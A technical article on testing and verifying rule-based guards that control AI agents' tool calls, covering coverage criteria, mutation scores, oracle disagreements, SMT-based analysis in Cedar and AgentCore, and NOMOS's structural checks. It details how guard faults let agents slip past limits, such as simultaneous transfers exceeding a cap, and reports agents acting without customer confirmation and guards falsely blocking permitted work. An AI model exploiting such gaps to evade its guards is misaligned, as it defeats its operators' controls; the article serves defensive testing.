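The hardest faults to detect were changes to the combining algorithm, for instance from "any denial wins" to "the first matching rule wins". The suites caught fewer than 11% of them. The algorithm matters only when rules with different effects apply to the same request, and a suite that tests one rule at a time may never include such a request. Martin and Xie also explain that changing the algorithm often makes no difference where rules rarely overlap. Their figures count these equivalent mutants as misses, so the true detection rate may be higher.

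Agent guards can have the same fault. A team that moves its rules from a first-match engine to a forbid-wins engine changes how they combine, even if it copies each rule correctly.

Xu and colleagues tested the stricter criteria in a 2018 paper. They used a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to generate a test suite for each criterion. They planted 14 types of fault in policies with 12 to 1,280 rules. The table gives the mutation score for each suite, with the number of tests in brackets. The largest policy is an enlarged version of iTrust, and two intermediate sizes gave almost the same scores.

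| Policy | Rules | Rule coverage | Decision coverage | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kmarket | 12 | 63.6% (12) | 96.6% (32) | 97.7% (33) |
| Fedora | 12 | 56.4% (12) | 94.7% (27) | 97.9% (33) |
| Conference | 15 | 55.1% (15) | 86.9% (18) | 100% (27) |
| iTrust | 64 | 49.9% (64) | 62.9% (66) | 100% (197) |
| iTrust, largest | 1,280 | 50.0% (1,280) | 62.5% (1,282) | 100% (3,929) |

Rule-coverage tests detected none of the mutants in which a target or condition was always true. Each test already makes the rule's condition true, so it gives the same result if the condition is always true. This gap can be serious for an agent guard. AWS's refund policy has only one rule, so a single test with a $500 refund achieves full rule coverage. If someone deletes the policy's $1,000 limit, that test still passes, but the agent can refund any amount.

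On Microsoft's policy, one test per rule did better and detected four of the five mutants in which a rule matches every tool. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) describes how such exceptions arise. A test for one rule can expose another rule that has become too broad if the two have different effects. For example, when the `send_email` rule starts to block everything, the test that expects `search_documents` to be allowed fails. The AWS policy has no second rule to provide such a test.

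Removing the tests with missing or invalid values lowered the decision-coverage score for the conference policy from 86.9% to 72%. Such tests help reveal a wrong combining algorithm, because XACML's algorithms differ in how they treat a rule that produces an error. In Microsoft's engine, tests with missing values instead check whether a prohibition silently stops applying.

Decision coverage did much worse on iTrust than on the smaller policies, mostly because of which fault types were used. Earlier studies had used about eight of the 14 types, and with only those eight, decision coverage scored 100% on iTrust. The other six include faults that remove one part of a target, like the forgotten medicine in Kmarket. Decision coverage can miss these because it does not test the parts separately. A mutation score therefore means little unless the reader knows which fault types were used.

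MC/DC detected the most faults but needed about three times as many tests on iTrust. On average, decision coverage detected almost five mutants per test, and MC/DC detected 2.6. Xu and colleagues suggest starting with decision coverage when time is short and using a suite like the MC/DC one before deployment.

### Why MC/DC later scored about 50%

Two years later, Xu and colleagues applied MC/DC to four new policies. They used the same 14 types of fault, but this time the scores were much lower:

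| New policy | Rules | MC/DC score | MC/DC tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| fedora2 | 32 | 56.5% | 70 |
| fedora3 | 212 | 51.5% | 250 |
| fedora4 | 612 | 50.5% | 650 |
| fedora5 | 312 | 74.2% | 631 |

The researchers had built these policies from the Fedora policy by adding rules and more complex expressions. The surviving mutants all came from four types of fault. One removes part of a target. The other three prevent a rule from ever taking effect, by deleting it, making its target always false, or making its condition always false.

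This is surprising at first, since MC/DC includes a test that triggers every rule it can reach. The 2022 theory by Xu and colleagues suggests an explanation. A test detects a fault only if it reaches the faulty part, the part gives a different result than the correct version would, and this difference changes the final decision. MC/DC tests reach each part and usually produce a different result there, but the final decision also depends on the other rules.

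Consider a policy that allows emails by default and has two prohibitions. One rule denies emails to outside addresses, and the other denies emails with attachments. A tester writes three tests:

| Email | Expected decision | After deleting the rule on outside addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside address, attachment | Deny | Deny |
| Inside address, attachment | Deny | Deny |
| Inside address, no attachment | Allow | Allow |

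Each rule applies in one test and does not apply in another, so apart from error cases the suite satisfies MC/DC. Deleting the first rule changes no test results, because the rule on attachments still blocks the first email, but the guard then allows emails without attachments to outside addresses. A fourth test with such an email would detect the fault.

Such overlaps probably explain the low scores. When rules with the same effect overlap, a suite can trigger every rule without showing that any particular one is needed. Agent policies may be prone to this, since teams often add prohibitions after an incident without removing older ones. To test a prohibition properly, the tester needs a call that it blocks and the rest of the policy would allow.

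The 2020 paper's remedy is to generate tests directly from the mutants. For each mutant, a solver looks for a request that meets all three requirements. If there is none, the mutant is equivalent, so nobody has to inspect it by hand. The resulting suites detected every non-equivalent mutant, which is unsurprising because the researchers scored the tests on the same mutants used to generate them.

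The method also produces many tests. For the policy with 612 rules, it generated 1,901, compared with 650 for MC/DC. A version that removes redundant tests needed only 640 but took about four hours to generate them instead of 74 seconds. For large policies, Xu and colleagues recommend using MC/DC, then adding tests from mutants only for the types of fault that MC/DC tends to miss. People have to supply the correct decision for every generated request, so the size of the suite may matter more than computing time.

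### Pairs of values

Testers can also choose calls by combining the possible values of each field, without looking at the rules. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten fields with four values each give more than a million.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by assuming that most faults depend on only two fields. It requires every pair of values from different fields to appear together in at least one test. Each test contains many pairs, so a few dozen tests can cover the ten fields.

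Pairwise testing can miss faults that depend on three fields. Microsoft's matrix of two roles, two environments and five tools has 20 combinations, and 10 tests are enough to include every pair of values. One of those tests must combine `write_file` with the development environment, but its role can be either reader or admin. The false allow occurs only for the reader, so a suite that uses the admin in that test will miss it even though the suite covers every pair.

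*Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* proposes using the rules to decide how many fields to combine. If a permission never depends on more than *k* fields, the suite tests every combination of values for those *k* fields. In Microsoft's matrix, the decision can depend on all three fields, so the tester would have to run all 20 combinations.

Pretschner and colleagues compared pairwise and random tests on policies for a library, a hospital, an auction site and a meeting system. The policies had 37 to 130 rules. When the pairs came from the roles, permissions and contexts alone, the tests did no better than the same number of random ones. Some strategies that also used the rules did better, and two of the eight they tried beat random testing on all four policies.

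Another successful strategy used only requests that fitted a rule's role, permission and context. This produced one test per rule in these policies, on average 17% of all possible tests, and beat random testing on three of the four policies. The researchers write that they cannot really explain this. Their choice of mutants may be part of the reason. Many of the mutants reverse a rule's effect or replace its role with another, and a request that fits the original rule is good at detecting such changes. Xu and colleagues also planted faults that make a rule too broad, which a request that fits the original rule usually cannot detect.

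All four policies were small enough to test completely. The library policy, for example, had only 280 combinations of role, permission and context. For an agent guard of similar size with fixed lists of values, running every combination may be easier than choosing which ones to run, although people would still have to label the results.

### From fixed values to free text

The criteria also apply to agent policies whose rules have the same structure. A Cedar rule has a target and a condition, and a Codex or Claude Code policy has rules that can overlap. In any of these languages, a tester can delete each rule, reverse its effect or remove its condition.

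Arguments are harder to test thoroughly. The XACML examples mostly compare a field with a value from a short list, such as "liquor" or "medicine", but an agent's arguments can contain shell commands, web addresses or whole documents. A condition on such an argument still has only two ordinary outcomes, true and false, so two tests can cover it completely. For the Codex rule on `gh pr view`, one matching command and an unrelated command such as `ls` are enough. Neither test reveals that the rule misses a command with an option between `pr` and `view`.

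Numeric limits pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Testing AWS's "$500 or less" rule with refunds of $100 and $900 satisfies MC/DC, apart from the error case, but misses the rule's fault. None of the 14 fault types that Xu and colleagues used changes a numeric limit, so catching all of them would not show that a suite tests the limit. Martin and Xie likewise note that their mutants leave out many possible mistakes in functions and attribute values.

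Teams that want to use mutation testing on an agent policy should therefore add faults that people make in such files. Useful ones include:

- changing `<` to `<=`, or moving a limit by one
- removing the last word of a command pattern
- replacing an exact match with a partial one
- misspelling a tool's name
- removing the phrase that sends a call to a person for approval

Rules that depend on earlier calls need to be tested with sequences of calls. *ToolGuardian* describes an experiment, meant to find out which parts of a policy matter, with 12 scenarios that tested a single call and eight that tested a workflow of several calls. When the rules about combinations of calls were removed, the policy still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, so a suite of single calls would not have detected the missing rules. It decided only four of the eight workflows correctly, and allowed four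 that it should have denied.

Those proportions come from one policy and a small set of scenarios, so they may not apply exactly elsewhere. *ToolGuardian* says future policy development should include rule-coverage tests and mutation tests.

Rule coverage has no clear meaning for a guard that uses a language model to apply a prose policy, because the text has no fixed set of conditions to count. A tester can still delete a sentence from the policy and check, over repeated trials, whether any test result changes.

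### What a coverage figure counts

Two tools can report different coverage for the same tests because they define coverage differently. Martin and Xie count a rule as covered if a request matches the rule's target while the decision is still open, even if the rule's condition is then false. Xu and colleagues count it only if the rule produces its effect. A purchase of five drinks therefore covers Kmarket's second rule only under Martin and Xie's definition.

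The difference matters for products that list every matching rule, as `codex execpolicy check` does, because a team could easily calculate coverage from that list. If one rule allows all `git` commands and another forbids `git push`, the output for a single `git push` test lists both rules, which looks like full coverage. But the forbidding rule determined the decision, and no test has shown what the allowing rule does by itself.

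Other percentages don't show how many of a policy's rules the tests used. Microsoft's `8/8 scenarios passed` is a pass rate, and a suite with only one scenario would also score 100% if it passed. The percentage in Rampart's benchmark is a block rate for known attacks.

Before relying on a coverage figure, a team should find out what the tool counts as covered and what total it divides by. A list of uncovered rules is usually more useful than the percentage, because each entry points to a missing test or to a rule that can never take effect.

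### The rule that nobody wrote

Suppose the agent with Microsoft's five-rule policy also has a tool called `export_records`, which its owner wants to block. The policy's author forgets to write the rule, so the default allows the tool. The existing suite still has 100% rule coverage because it triggers all five rules. Coverage would be lower, at five out of six rules (83%), if the author had written the missing rule but no test for it.

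The same limit applies to every measure based only on the policy and the tests. Decision coverage and MC/DC count only conditions in the file, so they leave out any missing rule. Mutation testing can simulate a forgotten rule by deleting an existing one, but it can't delete a rule the author never wrote. Suppose two owners have the same policy and tests, but only one is willing to let the agent export records. Any such measure gives both the same score, even though the policy is wrong for one of them.

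Mutants with an extra rule can help reveal a rule missing from the policy. If a mutant adds a rule that denies `export_records`, the suite can detect the change only if it includes a call to that tool. Someone then has to decide whether the call should be allowed, and may notice that the policy has no rule for it. But it is hard to know which rules to add. Pretschner and colleagues included mutants of this kind, but their generator used only names that already appeared in some rule, so it never produced a mutant for a role in the hospital policy that had no rules. Martin and Xie's random tests had a similar limit because they combined only values found in the policy.

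To find missing rules, the tester needs a list from outside the policy file, such as the agent's list of tools. Including `export_records`, the agent has seven tools and the suite calls only six, so the gap is visible. Written requirements and reports of past incidents can provide more cases.

Such lists also have gaps. A tool list includes `export_records`, but it doesn't show that exporting one customer's record may be acceptable while exporting the whole database is not. A single test of either case would make the tool look covered, even if the other case was never tested.

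## Who decides what the right answer to each test is?

Coverage and mutation scores assume the expected decisions are correct, but someone or something has to supply those decisions and may get some wrong. Testers call the source of the expected decisions the oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem.

If a test's expected decision is wrong but the policy is right, the test fails, and someone may "repair" a rule that was working. If both are wrong, the test passes, because when a call can only be allowed or denied, there is only one wrong answer. For example, AWS's rule for refunds of "$500 or less" wrongly denies a refund of exactly $500. Someone writing tests who thinks the rule is correct will expect that denial, so the boundary test that should expose the mistake will pass.

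### Five sources of expected decisions

| Source | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's author | Typing errors, wrong priorities | The author's own misunderstanding of the requirement |
| A second person | The first author's wrong assumptions | Gaps and ambiguities in the document both people read |
| A written company policy | Rules that depart from the document | Anything the document omits or leaves vague |
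| An earlier version of the policy file | Accidental changes | Mistakes already in the earlier version |
| A language model | Many kinds, since it can label thousands of calls | Misreadings it shares with the model that wrote the rules |

Microsoft's tutorial uses two of these sources. The policy's author supplies the answers for the eight scenarios, and the regression check treats the earlier version's answer as correct. The second approach works for the `transfer_funds` edit, but recording every old decision as correct would also preserve the reader role's permission to transfer funds in development.

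A language model is the cheapest source of labels. Yu and colleagues tested one while auditing the hand-written rules they used to count policy violations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversation before each sampled call and the policy clauses that the rules covered, but not the rules' verdicts. The model and the rules disagreed on 77 of 159 calls. The sample contained a fixed mix of violations and clean calls, so this rate does not apply to calls in general, but the causes are informative:

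| Cause of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong about facts in the record | 30 |
| The policy could be read in two ways | 43 |
| The hand-written rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

In four of the 30 factual errors, the model decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. A program that compares two times would not make that mistake. The 43 disagreements about meaning are harder to resolve, because neither a better model nor better code can determine what the company intended.

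### Two readings of one clause

The calls came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The policy text reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) requires the benchmark's airline agent to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before changing a booking.

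Suppose a customer wants to change a flight and add a bag. The agent lists both changes, the customer answers "yes" once, and the agent makes two tool calls. The second call violates the policy if each action needs its own confirmation, but complies if one confirmation covers everything the agent has just listed.

Yu and colleagues counted violations under both readings for an agent with no guard:

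| Domain | Calls that change data | Violations, one "yes" per action | Violations, one "yes" per announced batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 353 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Retail | 611 | 30.8% | 13.6% |

Both columns use the same agent, conversations and other rules. For the airline, the choice of reading alone changes about 100 calls from violations to permitted actions.

Each reading has reasonable arguments in its favor. A customer who agrees to two listed changes presumably wants both and would find a second question tiresome. But Yu and colleagues argue that an agent that retries after a failure can drift far from what the customer approved, so their guard requires fresh consent for each attempt. They also think the policy's wording supports the stricter reading. Only the airline can settle the matter, and it may never have considered the question, since human staff would handle such cases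 by common sense.

A test suite won't reveal this ambiguity if every sample conversation contains only one change, because both readings then give the same expected decisions. The tester needs a case with two changes and one "yes", and has to ask the policy's owner which decision is correct. Until the owner decides, it is more honest to report the results under both readings, as Yu and colleagues do.

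The same clause also caused a dispute over whether the agent had properly listed the details first. This accounted for 19 of the 43 disagreements about meaning, and the other 24 concerned the number of confirmations. The hand-written rules did not check the listing, because code cannot easily recognise one in free text. *PROBE* (2026) describes a similar limit in a simulated flight-booking system. Code checked 16 of the system's 20 policies, but during training a judge that relied partly on a language model checked the other four, including explicit confirmation.

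### Guard code that must pass its own tests

Companies already have written policies, so one approach is to generate both the rules and the tests from them. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research built such a pipeline (*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, 2025) and tried it on the airline policy of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench.

A language model reads the policy document and assigns each requirement to the tools it governs. The model then writes examples of calls that comply with each requirement and calls that violate it. A model turns these examples into tests, inventing the data that the guard would look up. In one test, a customer tries to book economy seats for three passengers when only two are left, so the guard should refuse.

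Next, a model writes the guard's code. The pipeline runs a type checker and the generated tests, returns any errors to the model, and repeats until all the tests pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.

Passing these tests shows that the code agrees with the model's own examples. As a separate check, one of the researchers wrote 61 tests by hand and another reviewed them. They cover the six tools, out of 14, that change data. The average pass rates were:

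| Model that wrote the code | Who assigned requirements to tools | Hand-written tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | People | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | People | 72% |
| GPT-4o | People | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 75% |

In the fully automatic version (the last row), the guards failed a quarter of the hand-written tests on average. Failures were more common on calls the guard should allow, which means false blocks. The researchers attribute these failures to invented code that stopped the guard from finishing.

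Even so, on the 22 benchmark tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids, the guards raised the share that the agent completed correctly in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50%. But these tasks contain only forbidden requests, so they cannot measure the harm from false blocks. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) later tested guards from this pipeline on 26 tasks that require a change to a booking. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the number of tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 13 to 5.

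The models in Zwerdling and colleagues' experiment are now old, and newer ones may write better guards. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model compiled 16 rules from the τ²-bench airline policy in a single call, and the rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The expected decisions came from a reference set of rules that people had checked, so the score measures agreement with that reference, including any mistakes in it.

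### When rules and tests share an error

An automatic pipeline can make the same error in both the rules and the tests it generates, for example by missing a passage of the policy. It then produces neither a rule nor a test for that passage, so no test exposes the omission. In Zwerdling and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4o found an average of 77% of the policy passages relevant to each tool.

The other cause is that the model misreads a requirement and writes a wrong example, which becomes a wrong test. The repair loop then changes correct code until it agrees with that test. The software's documentation, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, therefore keeps the two steps separate so that a person can review the examples first and, for instance, remove a wrong one.

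A second model is a weak substitute for that person. Kang and colleagues had one model turn the τ²-bench airline policy into checklists and another compare them with the policy, but they warn that agreement between the two models is not independent validation. They then audited the checklists by hand and found that they stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly and eight partly, and omitted one, which forbids changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklists also gave a free-baggage allowance as three bags instead of four.

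The baggage error shows why the source of a test matters. If one model writes a rule from the checklist and another writes a test from the same checklist, both will set the limit at three free bags, and the test will pass. A tester who works from the original policy will expect the guard to allow a fourth free bag, so that tester's test will fail and expose the mistake.

*ActPlane* (2026) separates writing the tests from writing the policy more strictly. One AI agent wrote two compliant and three violating action sequences for each of 38 rules, without seeing the guard's policy language. Another agent translated the rules into that language without seeing the sequences. This keeps the translator from fitting the policy to the tests, but both agents read the same rules, so ambiguous wording can mislead them in the same way.

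People who write rules by hand can make the same mistake as a model. Yu and colleagues compared the rules their system had compiled with the hand-written set on recorded airline conversations. The compiled rules refused 228 calls, and the hand-written rules also refused all of them. Some of these refusals were wrong, even though both sets of rules agreed on them.

The error came from misreading the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", which led both sets of rules to block every call to `update_reservation_flights` for a basic economy booking. But that tool also changes the cabin class, and another clause allows a customer to change cabin while keeping the same flights. Comparing the two sets could not reveal these false blocks, because both contained the same error.

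The researchers found them by giving a language model the full policy and the conversation, then checking its answers. In one task, the model objected to three wrong refusals of a cabin change but accepted a fourth because it too misread the basic economy sentence. The mistake also raised the violation rate from 63.5% to 66.3%, because ten of the 234 airline violations were cabin changes that broke no other rule.

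Having a second person choose the expected decisions helps most with slips and private assumptions, which two people are unlikely to share. It helps less when both people start from the same misleading sentence, and it cannot reveal a requirement the company never wrote down. The second person should therefore work from the complete policy and past cases, and choose the expected decisions before seeing the rules or the guard's output. If the two people disagree, the policy's owner can decide, and the team can add the answer to both the written policy and the test suite.

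*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a formal specification of a policy, code that checks compliance with the policy, and machine-checked proofs that the code matches the specification. A person no longer has to inspect all the code, but still has to check that the specification expresses what the policy means.

### The same call after different histories

Sometimes a test has no right answer because its input leaves out something the decision depends on. AWS's refund policy depends only on the amount, so a call for a $200 refund has a definite answer, "allow". Suppose the company adds a requirement that the customer must first agree to the refund. The expected decision for the same call now depends on what happened before it:

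| Before the agent calls `process_refund` for $200 | One "yes" per refund | One "yes" per announced batch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent offers a $200 refund, and the customer agrees | Allow | Allow |
| The customer asks how much a refund would be, but never agrees to one | Deny | Deny |
| The customer agrees to a $20 refund | Deny | Deny |
| The customer agrees once to two $200 refunds, and the first has already gone through | Deny | Allow |

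The call is identical in all four rows, so a guard that receives only the call must give the same decision each time. If it can only allow or deny, it will be wrong in at least one row. The history is enough to determine the right answer in the first three rows, but the answer in the last depends on how the company interprets its confirmation rule.

Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *Y* equal 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it does not. The probability that the call complies, given both the call and the history, is *p(H, A)*. A guard that sees only the call gives it a score *g(A)* between 0 and 1, and its error is the average of *(Y − g(A))²*. The smallest error that any such guard can achieve is:

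E[*p(H, A)*(1 − *p(H, A)*)] + E[Var(*p(H, A)* | *A*)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from leaving the history out. This extra error is zero only if the probability of compliance is the same after every history that leads to a given call. A more powerful model cannot reduce this error, because the missing information is not in the input.

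Suppose 100 conversations lead to the same $200 refund call, and the customer has agreed in 90 of them. With the history, the right decision is clear each time, so the first term is zero. Without the history, the best score is 0.9, and the error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A guard that allows all the calls makes 10 false allows, and one that denies them all makes 90 false blocks. A guard could instead ask for confirmation every time, but 90 of those questions would be unnecessary.

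This problem affects much of the airline policy. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of its 43 requirements as impossible to check from the call's arguments alone. According to their catalogue, 10 of these depend only on stored records, such as the customer's membership level, which a guard could look up itself. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation.

A test for such a requirement must therefore include the relevant history. The tester can supply the whole conversation or a field that summarises it, such as `customer_confirmed: true`. A field is easier to test, but another part of the system has to set it correctly. Yu and colleagues' guard takes such facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent's claim that the customer agreed does not count as consent.

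A guard can fail to recognise consent. In one of Kang and colleagues' trials, the customer confirmed the changes and the payment and asked the agent to go ahead, but a verifier based on Gemini 2.5 Pro blocked the call because the reply was not literally "yes". A test that starts with `customer_confirmed: true` would miss this false block, so the suite also needs conversations in which customers agree, refuse or change their minds in their own words.

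## Can a policy be checked against every possible request instead of samples?

Policy analysis uses logic to determine whether a policy satisfies a general statement, such as "the guard never allows a refund of $200 or more", for every possible call. A validation suite, by contrast, covers only the calls that somebody thought of and labelled. Policy analysis doesn't require labelled calls, but somebody still has to choose the right statement to check.

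### From three samples to a proof

Suppose a shop's only rule permits refunds under $200. A tester tries $199, $200 and $201, and expects the guard to allow the first and deny the other two. These tests catch the common mistake of writing `<=` instead of `<`. Later, someone adds a rule that permits refunds to platinum customers and forgets to set a limit. The three tests use an ordinary customer, so they still pass, but the agent can now refund $5,000 to a platinum customer.

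An analysis finds this fault in three steps:

1. A program translates the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Let *x* be the amount, and let *p* be true for platinum customers. The original rule becomes *x* < 200, and the two rules together become (*x* < 200 or *p*).
2. The tester states the property, and the program adds its opposite, *x* ≥ 200, as a further condition.
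3. A solver searches for values that make both the formula and the added condition true.

With the original rule, the solver must find a number that is both below 200 and at least 200. No such number exists, which proves that the rule never allows a refund of $200 or more. With both rules, *x* = 200 and a platinum customer satisfy all the constraints. This is a counterexample, a specific request that the policy allows but the property excludes. The tester can add it to the suite as an ordinary test.

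The solver works on the inequalities themselves instead of trying each amount, since a whole number in Cedar has 2⁶⁴ possible values. Such programs are called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source toolkit that translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. AWS has proved the translation correct in both directions, so if the analysis confirms a property, the property holds for every request, and if it reports a violation, a violating request exists. This is possible because Cedar has no loops or stateful operations. AWS notes that general-purpose languages such as Python are too expressive to analyse easily.

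A policy that denies everything would also satisfy the property about large refunds, so the tester needs a second property to find false blocks. "The guard allows every refund under $200" is too broad, because it requires the guard to allow a refund of −$50. The tester should limit this property to amounts above zero and add a third that requires the guard to deny refunds of zero or less.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

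Few teams have a complete list of properties. Change-impact analysis doesn't need one. It compares two versions of a policy and finds the requests they decide differently. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that does this for XACML policies.

Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart. Each step is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the role is "student" or the action is "assign", and each path ends in permit, deny or "not applicable". Margrave keeps the diagram small by storing identical branches only once. To compare two policies, it merges their diagrams into one in which each path ends in a pair of decisions, such as "deny before, permit now".

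In the paper's example, a university lets professors assign grades and then adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades. A careless edit gives the assistants all the rights of professors. Margrave lists eight combinations of role, action and grade type that the new version permits and the old one did not. Four of them involve external grades, so an administrator can spot the mistake by reading the list, without first specifying a property to check. After the correction, every difference between the old and new versions involves assistants and internal grades.

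Margrave was fast even on the hardware of the time. It took about two seconds to load the policy of a real conference-management system, which had 50 yes-or-no variables, and two milliseconds to compare two versions. However, it supported only part of XACML, leaving out complex conditions and different data types. Checking a limit such as "under $200" requires a solver that can handle numbers.

Cedar's toolkit also compares two versions of a policy. For each type of request, it reports whether the new version is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each version allows something the other does not. In an AWS example, one rule lets users view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. The toolkit reports that the new version is "less permissive" because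 this prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

An edit that seems to tighten a policy can also loosen it by mistake. For example, a rule might allow a discount except on limited-edition products, and an editor might add a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version refused, now gets the discount. AWS's sample output labels the discount tool "more permissive" but does not list the affected orders, so the editor still has to work out which ones changed.

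A tester can also use the comparison to check a property, such as the $200 limit. The tester writes a reference policy that permits every refund under $200 and nothing else, then compares the real policy with it. If the result for the refund tool is "equivalent" or "less permissive", the real policy never allows a refund of $200 or more. Either of the other two results means that it does.

Change-impact analysis has other uses. In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie (2007) use it to produce test requests. According to Yu and colleagues, the latest version of the Progent guard uses a solver to classify each policy update as narrowing or expanding what the agent may do.

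Comparing two versions of a policy cannot reveal a fault that both share, and it can detect differences only in the parts of a decision that it models. In Microsoft's tutorial, an edit to a message turned "ask a person" into "deny", but the engine returned `deny` both before and after the edit, so a comparison of allowed requests would have reported that the two versions were equivalent.

### What AgentCore checks

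AgentCore generates a policy schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the schema gives each tool parameter a type, such as a whole number or a string.

AgentCore then validates each policy against the schema. In an example from AWS's *Policy create and update*, a policy names the tool `nonExistentTool`. AgentCore rejects the policy and returns an error stating that no connected gateway defines that action. The same check would catch the misspelled `send_emial`, which Microsoft's structural check accepts.

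Running the validator is safer than copying from the documentation. AWS's example of a policy that passes validation uses `context.amount`, but the schema page allows only fields under `context.input`.

A rule can match the schema and still be useless. AWS gives an example of a rule that no request can satisfy because it requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, where the author meant "or". Another rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, so its condition excludes nothing. Cedar's analysis finds both faults. It also finds permissions that have no effect because another rule already permits the same requests or a prohibition blocks them, as with the gold customers who could get no refunds.

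A setting controls whether this second stage runs. With `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, AgentCore analyses a new policy together with all the existing ones and rejects it if the analysis finds a problem. With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, it checks only the schema. The strict setting is better for catching mistakes, but it can also reject a policy that a team may well want, such as an unconditional permission for a harmless lookup tool.

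These built-in checks look for rules that would be odd in any policy, so they cannot detect a sensible-looking rule with the wrong limit. For example, AWS's rule for refunds of "$500 or less" tests for amounts below 500. The checks miss this error because the rule names a real tool, some requests satisfy its condition, and it conflicts with nothing. To find the error, the tester has to state that the guard must allow a refund of exactly $500.

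AgentCore also checks policies against all possible arguments while the agent is running. When the agent requests its list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policy would deny whatever the arguments. This keeps the model from attempting calls that would always be denied, but it makes some false blocks harder to notice. If a faulty rule denies every refund, the refund tool disappears from the list, and the logs may contain no refused calls to investigate.

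### Rules that depend on earlier events

AWS says customers now write AgentCore policies in Dogwood. Cedar's analysis cannot check Dogwood's temporal conditions, which depend on earlier events, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS created a separate language for this reason. An example command in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* creates a temporal rule under the strict setting, so acceptance under that setting may not mean that the rule's temporal condition has been analysed.

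Temporal rules are easy to get wrong. Dogwood records a "request" event when the agent makes an authorised call and a "response" event when the tool succeeds. One of AWS's rules forbids a transfer if another finished within the last minute. If the author writes "request" instead of "response", the rule matches the call being checked and forbids every transfer, including the first. The analysis would flag a tool that a plain Cedar policy always denies, but the team has to find this fault by testing, and any single transfer will reveal it.

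Mixing up the same two words can also cause a false allow that is harder to find. InfoQ describes a policy with a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A policy that adds up requests denies the third transfer, but one that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished yet. A test suite that waits for each transfer to finish before sending the next never tests this case.

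Teams can keep some of the certainty by writing their hard limits as plain Cedar prohibitions. A prohibition overrides every permission, so if a rule forbids refunds of $200 or more, no permission can allow one, with or without temporal conditions.

### Checking rules against the tools

NOMOS, the system Yu and colleagues use to turn written policies into rules, can find some faults with simple set operations, without a solver. A NOMOS rule blocks certain tools either while a condition is true or until it becomes true. For each condition, people list in advance the tools that can end the block by changing the condition, and the arguments that the condition reads.

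The retail rule blocked every tool until the user had logged in, so the two lookup tools that perform the login were in both the set of blocked tools and the set of tools that lift the block. NOMOS removes those two from the blocked set and keeps the rest of the rule.

NOMOS checks arguments the same way. If a condition reads a reservation number but the tool takes no such argument, the condition's arguments and the tool's don't overlap, so NOMOS stops applying the rule to that tool. If a condition depends on a login tool the agent doesn't have, nothing can satisfy the condition, so NOMOS rejects the whole rule.

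Yu and colleagues counted these defects in the drafts for two customer-service tasks:

| Structural defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule also covers read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads arguments that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
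| The rule covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total repaired or rejected | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The candidates came from five runs of the same model on each policy, so these counts may include the same misunderstanding several times. After merging duplicates and dropping rules that too few runs produced, NOMOS kept ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer. When the researchers left out all the checks, most of the rules in the final set could not work.

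Using a stronger model did not remove the problem. Of 91 candidate rules from a frontier model, six read an argument that their tool does not accept. One rule in the model's final set required a login before any of the 14 airline tools could run, but the airline agent has no login tool. NOMOS checks rules when it loads the file and dropped this one. Otherwise, the guard would have refused every call.

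A solver that examines each request in isolation could miss the login fault. The policy allows requests from a logged-in user, and such a request is possible in theory, so the rule looks satisfiable. The fault is in how the user becomes logged in, and NOMOS can detect it only because people have listed the tools that perform a login.

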